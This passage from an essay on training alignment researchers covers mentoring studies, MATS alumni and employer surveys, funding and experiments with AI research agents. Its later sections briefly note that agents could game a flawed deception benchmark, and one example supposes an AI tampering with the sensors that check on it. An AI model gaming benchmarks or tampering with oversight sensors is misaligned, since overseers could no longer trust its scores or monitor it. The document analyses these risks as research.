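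| Postdocs took part in discussions | Good progress from third to fourth year | 5.1 (1.7 to 15.6) |
| Senior students took part in discussions | Good progress from third to fourth year | 4.5 (1.4 to 14.6) |
| Senior students engaged with published research | Good progress from second to third year | 3.9 (1.1 to 13.9) |

Nothing the supervisors did significantly predicted progress. Having postdocs in the lab also made no significant difference unless they joined in. In interviews with 82 of the students, the most common kinds of help from postdocs were hands-on teaching and feedback. *Mentoring Relationships Between Doctoral Students and Postdocs in the Lab Sciences* (Blaney, Kang and colleagues, 2020) later examined these relationships in more detail.

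The paper says that students with active postdocs were over four times as likely to improve, which overstates the result because 4.2 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 25% of students without active postdocs improve steadily, their odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.2 gives 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance, which is a little over twice as likely. The confidence intervals are also very wide, and the researchers tested many possible predictors, so the four that reached significance probably look stronger than they are.

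Students can probably learn a lot from people a few years ahead of them, who are around much more often than the supervisor, though labs with lively discussions may also attract better students. Supervisors still matter because they choose the postdocs and influence whether anyone speaks up in meetings.

Most alignment programmes have few such people. Between meetings with their mentor, MATS fellows mostly have their research manager and other fellows who started the same day to turn to. If the finding carries over, MATS could try inviting fellows from the previous cohort, who are often still on their extension, to join the new fellows' research discussions. The effect might be smaller than in a biology lab, where a postdoc and a student can work side by side for years.

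Both Feldon studies also measure only part of research judgement. Students earn marks for a testable hypothesis and an honest account of other explanations, so the scores partly measure whether a student can tell when a result is wrong. They don't measure whether the question was worth the student's time, so a careful study of a deception probe that nobody needs could get full marks.

### Students who leave their mentor's topics

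Ma and colleagues come closer to measuring the choice of question, because they looked at what people achieved over a career. Good mentors attract good students, so it is hard to know who deserves the credit. The researchers therefore matched scientists who later won a prize with others who had very similar publications, citations, numbers of students and other measures up to the year of the prize. They then compared the mentors' students, counting only those students of future winners who graduated before the prize. Since the mentors looked alike at the time, they should have attracted similar students, and the two groups of students did get their first jobs at similarly ranked universities.

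Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize. With controls for the student's citations, the mentor's number of students and other factors, the estimate fell to 2.1 times. The controlled estimate for election to the National Academy of Sciences was 1.4 times. The paper's abstract gives a range of two to four times, which is higher than most of the controlled estimates.

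Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, such as how to select a problem or frame a question. That is close to research judgement, but they did not measure it. Students may also have noticed something about future winners that publication records don't capture, and mentors who win a prize may later be able to recommend former students for one. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research finding that prizes tend to stay within narrow networks of winners and the people they trained, which fits any of these explanations.

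The timing of the benefit may be the most useful result for anyone evaluating a training programme. Students of future winners had weaker records than the comparison group for about ten years after graduating, with 28 citations a year against 37, and overtook it only after that. An evaluator who compared the groups after five years would have concluded that the better mentors were worse. MATS's publication data for its ninth cohort cover about six months, which may be too short a period to judge its mentoring.

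Students did better when their topics differed more from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that students should use the mentor's tacit knowledge to do original work.

The finding about joint papers may partly reflect how many papers each person wrote in total. Suppose two people each write five papers with their supervisor. One leaves research after ten papers in total, and the other writes 100. Joint work makes up 50% of the first person's papers and 5% of the second's, even though both worked equally closely with the supervisor. Ma and colleagues controlled for citations and the number of coauthors, but not for the number of papers. People who already have good judgement may also be better able to leave a mentor's topic, in which case leaving is a sign of good judgement rather than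 a cause of it.

Other career data suggest that researchers can still learn from a later mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both doctoral students and postdocs in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018). The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their success than the doctoral one. If alignment is similar, a fellow's first job after MATS may matter more than the fellowship, although these researchers had already finished a doctorate before they met their second mentor.

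None of this counts against starting with a mentor's question, as most MATS fellows do. The students in these studies usually had years to learn from a supervisor before they moved on, and Ma and colleagues measured how far their work had moved from the supervisor's by the end of their careers, not in their first project. A fellow who spends ten weeks on the mentor's topic, continues it through the extension and then takes a job on the same agenda has had several years of training but may never have practised moving away from the mentor's work. MATS could give fellows that practice by reserving part of the extension for a question of their own, while the mentor is still there to criticise it.

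## What jobs, funding and AI research agents reward

A fellow who spends years on a mentor's topic may be unable to choose a better one, or may have no reason to try. Most research jobs come with an agenda set by somebody else, and people can do well in them without proposing their own. If this is why few graduates choose their own questions, better teaching won't change much, and employers and funders will have to fix the problem. The explanation is plausible, but it has to fit what graduates do, what employers say they need and who gets grants.

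### Where MATS alumni work

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned), and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently.

The survey offered this as an alternative to working or interning, so most of the 29% were probably self-employed researchers. We can't tell from this who chose their research questions. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones. Another wanted to work out how to break neural networks into parts, so that later research could build on the result. This person was also building a team and mentoring people, which sounds like level four of independence, whichever category they ticked.

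The 29% is about 21 people. If none of the alumni who didn't answer the survey were doing the same, the share among all of the roughly 157 alumni would be 13%.

Self-employment isn't always a choice, either. One alumnus called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had spent years applying for safety jobs and found short-term grants too stressful. Some people who are free to choose their research questions would apparently give up that freedom for a salary and colleagues. This fits the incentive explanation, but a few comments aren't enough to establish how common the feeling is.

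The 2025 alumni survey is more recent, but its employment figures are hard to believe. The table in *Where do MATS alumni go?* implies that about 101 of 106 respondents were at an AI safety organisation and about 86 were at a frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable models. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups. A safety team at such a company might count as both, but the table also puts 94% of the latest group of 18 at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, when they had barely finished MATS. The text beside the table gives "50–80%+" for safety organisations, although no cohort in the table is below 83%. The figures may include past jobs or mentors' employers, or somebody may have coded the answers wrongly. They don't reliably show where alumni work, and even accurate employment figures would not show who set the agenda there.

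### Founders, and who gets the credit

Some alumni did become independent researchers. After MATS, Marius Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research and Jessica Rumbelow went on to found Leap Labs. Timaeus also has MATS alumni among its founders. Starting an organisation around a research agenda is about as clear a sign of level four as the field has.

The programmes' contribution is harder to determine. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", but AI Safety Camp also counts two of Apollo's founders as alumni.

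Both programmes could be right to claim they made the difference. Suppose a founder would never have entered the field without the camp, or met the right collaborators without MATS. The organisation wouldn't exist if either programme had been missing, so each has a counterfactual effect of one organisation. A funder who added up the two programmes' impact reports would count two organisations, when only one exists. Splitting the credit equally corrects the total, but it is only an accounting convention.

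Neither claim is much evidence about teaching. A programme can be essential to a new organisation by introducing its founders to each other or to a funder. To find out whether it also improved their judgement, somebody would have to ask the founders how they chose their agenda, which others they rejected, and whether they would have made the same choice before the programme.

### Rewards for tractable problems

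Wentworth, whose self-criticism exercises are described earlier, thinks the field's rewards push people away from the most important questions. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or AI Safety Camp or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and produces some small but tangible results. He carries on because he feels he is making progress, and funders keep paying him.

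The effect can be large even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between a hard problem, where 5% have something to show after six months, and an easier one, where 80% do. If funders renew grants only for people with something to show, two or three people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easier one. After a single round of grants, about 94% of the remaining researchers work on the easier problem. Steiner makes a similar argument about the camp's fixed deadline.

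Wentworth acknowledges that this selection would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones to work on. But his complaint depends on their being the wrong ones, which he deliberately assumes here, referring readers to arguments elsewhere. Someone who thinks debate is a promising way to supervise powerful AI would say the funders were right to keep paying Bob.

Alice's story shows why a programme's results are hard to measure. She needed level-three judgement to recognise that she had no way forward, but doing so produced no publication. If Bob published and she didn't, Arb's count of new researchers would include him but not her.

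Wentworth attributes only part of the problem to incentives. A third newcomer, Carol, studies the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, but sees no way to begin. Within seconds she turns back to something easier, then finds a reason why it is useful. No funder has influenced her yet. She lacks either the technical knowledge to see a starting point or the patience to go without one for a while.

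He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He has tried training people instead, and now thinks there is no substitute for years of technical study. In 2022, he guessed that his exercises had saved participants about three years. The two views are compatible if the exercises help people reject poor ideas but don't give them the means to develop good ones. His evidence that physicists do better is mostly his own experience, including with people at a conference on alignment theory. Many of them were already working on the hard problems, so they are a poor guide to how a newly recruited physicist would do.

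### What employers ask for

MATS has twice asked people in the field what kinds of researcher they need. In winter and spring 2024, its staff held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, sorted researchers into three types. John Teichman held 23 more interviews for MATS at the end of 2025 and reported on them in *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*.

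| Type | Main strength | Demand in the 2024 interviews | Demand in the 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Original ideas that link theory to experiments and can start a new agenda | Very low at small organisations, higher in academia | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
| Iterator | Choosing and running experiments quickly | High almost everywhere | Still strongest, but AI may take over much of the routine work |
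| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

In 2024, demand for Connectors was low partly because the founder of a small organisation starts with an idea and hires people to pursue it, so has little use for a second person with a different idea. Several growing organisations were looking for a manager with good research taste, but said that taste seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise. They chose people who could compromise, since the existing leaders could supply the taste.

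This supports the incentive explanation at level four, but the interviews also suggest a shortage of ability. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee about hiring another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said there were plenty around whose ideas weren't very good. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. So people who can set good agendas are rewarded, but hardly anyone will pay a newcomer during the years it takes to become one. An Iterator can be useful to a team much sooner, and may develop taste by running many experiments and discussing them.

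Employers also know more about their own vacancies than about what the field lacks. If nobody has founded an organisation to work on an important question, no hiring manager will report a shortage of people for it. In the forum discussion of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, one of the people behind it said they had deliberately written little about the talent needed to found new organisations.

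By the end of 2025, the main shortage was of senior staff with time to supervise. Organisations that can't train people hire those who need little supervision, and Teichman reports that these are typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda. He describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop, which suggests that employers do reward judgement. They apparently want people who can choose the next experiment and the next project without much help, but mostly within a direction the organisation already has, so they reward levels two and three much more than level four.

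Some interviewees said that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They wanted each fellow's mentor to complete a standard evaluation that included taste and independence. Mentors at MATS already score every fellow, but not on taste or independence.

Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and the rise in demand for Connectors is a forecast. A reader who asked how well the 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, so there will be plenty of applicants, but they can't all work under the same few senior researchers.

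Some jobs also discourage people from pursuing certain questions. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. The employee said this affected which projects people took on, because they did not want to put time into work they might not be allowed to publish. This is one anonymous account, but it describes a reason to avoid certain questions that is unrelated to ability.

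### Whether MATS should teach research strategy

If most fellows will join a team that already has an agenda, MATS has less reason to teach them how to choose one. In his 2023 *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, Roman Leventov argued that it should do so anyway, because self-employed alignment researchers have to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science. He said that the field has no settled framework and that these researchers usually can't afford the regular experiments that help researchers at AI companies correct their mistakes. Doctoral students may absorb good scientific habits from a supervisor over several years, but fellows have only months, so he wanted MATS to teach philosophy of science directly. He found almost nothing about it in the previous cohort's seminars.

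A commenter pointed out that MATS explicitly aimed to place people at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic, and suggested that treating the programme as an incubator for independent researchers might be a mistake. Leventov conceded that research strategy is not the job of non-leading researchers at those organisations. But founders and self-employed researchers have to work out their own strategy, and MATS did not exist solely to supply staff to AI companies.

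The MATS organisers agreed, and said they wanted to help found new organisations as well as fill jobs at existing ones. They had already run several workshops on research strategy and offered confidential one-to-one help with it. They also planned more workshops on originality, which they took to include builder/breaker. Leventov accepted that MATS was already doing most of what he had asked for, though outsiders couldn't see it.

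Their remaining disagreement was about how many new ideas the field needs. Leventov thought that five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, would be about right given short timelines and limited resources. MATS staff were more sympathetic to Shimi's call for many more. So people can want newcomers to have better judgement without wanting more agendas, since someone with good judgement might look at the existing approaches and decide to join one.

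Fellows would have resisted compulsory teaching. In a report by yams and colleagues, fellows rated seminars lower when MATS made them attend than in two later programmes where attendance was optional. The lower ratings don't show that fellows learned less, however, and attendance at the optional seminars declined as fellows became busier with their projects. Optional teaching would therefore tend to lose people just when they had a real research decision to apply it to.

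A fellow who takes a junior job may not need research strategy skills for years. But if those skills take years to learn, it is risky to wait until a promotion requires them. Employers bear little of that risk because they can try to hire someone who already has the skills.

### Money for self-employed researchers

Someone who wants to work on a question no employer has chosen needs a grant, and much of the money comes from a small group of donors. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The recipients include individual researchers, universities and non-profits, but the total doesn't show how much individuals received.

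Funders of self-employed researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions, such as those of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. Self-employed researchers may therefore have less freedom than the term suggests. A graduate who needs money soon would be sensible to propose an extension of a mentor's work, even if they had a better idea of their own.

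This preference matters more because there are few funders. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 10% chance of appealing to any one funder. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten share one view of the field, the chance stays at 10%. The funders may still be right, since many speculative agendas are bad, but if they are wrong, the applicant has nowhere else to apply.

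*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 survey in which about 77% of respondents from the fourth to sixth cohorts had received funding after MATS, compared with about 25% from the seventh and eighth. The later cohorts had had less time to apply, more of their members may have had salaries, and the analysis counts a blank answer as no funding, so the difference doesn't show that grants became harder to get.

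Universities offer another way to stay independent, but the pay is much lower. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Incentives probably explain part of why so few graduates set their own research agendas. But they can't easily explain why Refine, which paid five people to do that, produced no radically new agenda, or why employers struggle to find people with good research taste. Weak incentives and a shortage of research taste both seem to be real problems, and each makes the other worse, because people get little paid practice at a skill that takes years to learn.

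### AI agents on problems with a score

AI systems could change these rewards by doing much of the work that employers now hire junior researchers for. The clearest evidence from alignment itself is the August 2026 study described earlier, in which AI agents devised training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also compared the agents with people. (The work came out of Anthropic's own fellowship programme.)

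For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score, which all five could see. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

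If training raises a model's honesty score from 0.40 to 0.85, it has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on a relevant failure, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

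The agents were also much cheaper than a human researcher. Five of them working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, excluding the cost of the chips. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

But the comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct one. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 scores would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about one standard deviation above. The agents' methods did work on an unseen benchmark, so the improvement is real,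 but the size of their lead over people is uncertain.

In another experiment, more directly about judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so on problems like these it may not be worth paying an expert to suggest where to start. But the agents could drop the human idea after a fair try, and all of them had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that they could manage without people's ideas.

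People still made the level-three decisions. Chen and colleagues chose the failures and the benchmarks, and they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. For deception, the agents trained against MASK, the benchmark that includes the secret service agent and the President. If a benchmark counts play-acting as lying, an agent will train a model to stop play-acting, and its score will go up. Smith and colleagues' doubts about labels therefore matter more when agents do the experiments, since agents can exploit a bad label far faster than a person could.

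Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents have nothing to optimise until someone notices the failure and decides how to measure it.

### AI agents on open questions

Agents did much worse without a score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the agents' papers as conference reviewers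 would.

The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly. But the original authors rejected both papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they then made mistakes that anyone who has supervised a newcomer would recognise. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days writing a paper in which it argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

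Both agents could ask an AI reviewer for criticism, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and treated the most damaging objections much like the minor ones. Newcomers doing builder/breaker can also fail to give the most damaging objections more weight. A programme that teaches newcomers only to list objections teaches them something AI systems can already do fairly well.

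Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the results. They published the reviews and whatever logs they could release so that others could judge. Repeating the question about tables with different software and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or tool caused them.

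They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could give quite different results. For now, the two studies' findings are compatible. When an agent can compare results by a numerical score, it can try hundreds of methods and needs little judgement to pick the best one. On an open question, it has to decide whether a test failed because the idea was bad or because the test was, and in these cases it decided too soon. People supplied the research questions in both studies, so neither shows whether an agent can choose a good one.

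### Judgement when experiments are cheap

Both studies imply that employers will pay less for someone who can only carry out a given experiment. Teichman's interviewees expect demand for junior staff who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years, and research taste to become more valuable. If they are right, the incentive explanation will weaken, because graduates will have a stronger reason to learn to choose questions. But not every kind of judgement would become more valuable. On the problems they studied, Chen and colleagues found no detectable benefit from an expert's sense of which method to try, though it was still valuable to decide which failures mattered and what to count as success.

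Faster experiments could also help people learn by showing them much sooner whether a question was any good. A newcomer with a deception probe could ask an agent to test it overnight on responses that contain no lie, and drop the idea the next morning if the probe failed. A fellow might choose and test five questions in ten weeks, instead of the one they have time for now. They would learn more if they wrote down a prediction before seeing each result, as with a mentor's verdicts.

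Agents might equally remove the practice that people learn from. yams and colleagues say that Iterators develop taste by working through many experiments, and much of that work is what agents now do best. Interviewees told Teichman that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept poor code without noticing. A newcomer could make the same mistake in research and accept an agent's confident negative result because it comes with a hundred tidy experiments.

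AI also makes good judgement harder to recognise in an applicant, as the results of MATS's test of research taste suggest. Employers already rely most on having worked with someone, or on a trusted colleague who has, and they have more reason to do so when a chatbot can write a convincing research critique. That helps newcomers who get into a fellowship with a well-known mentor, and makes it harder for anyone outside such fellowships to show that they have good judgement.
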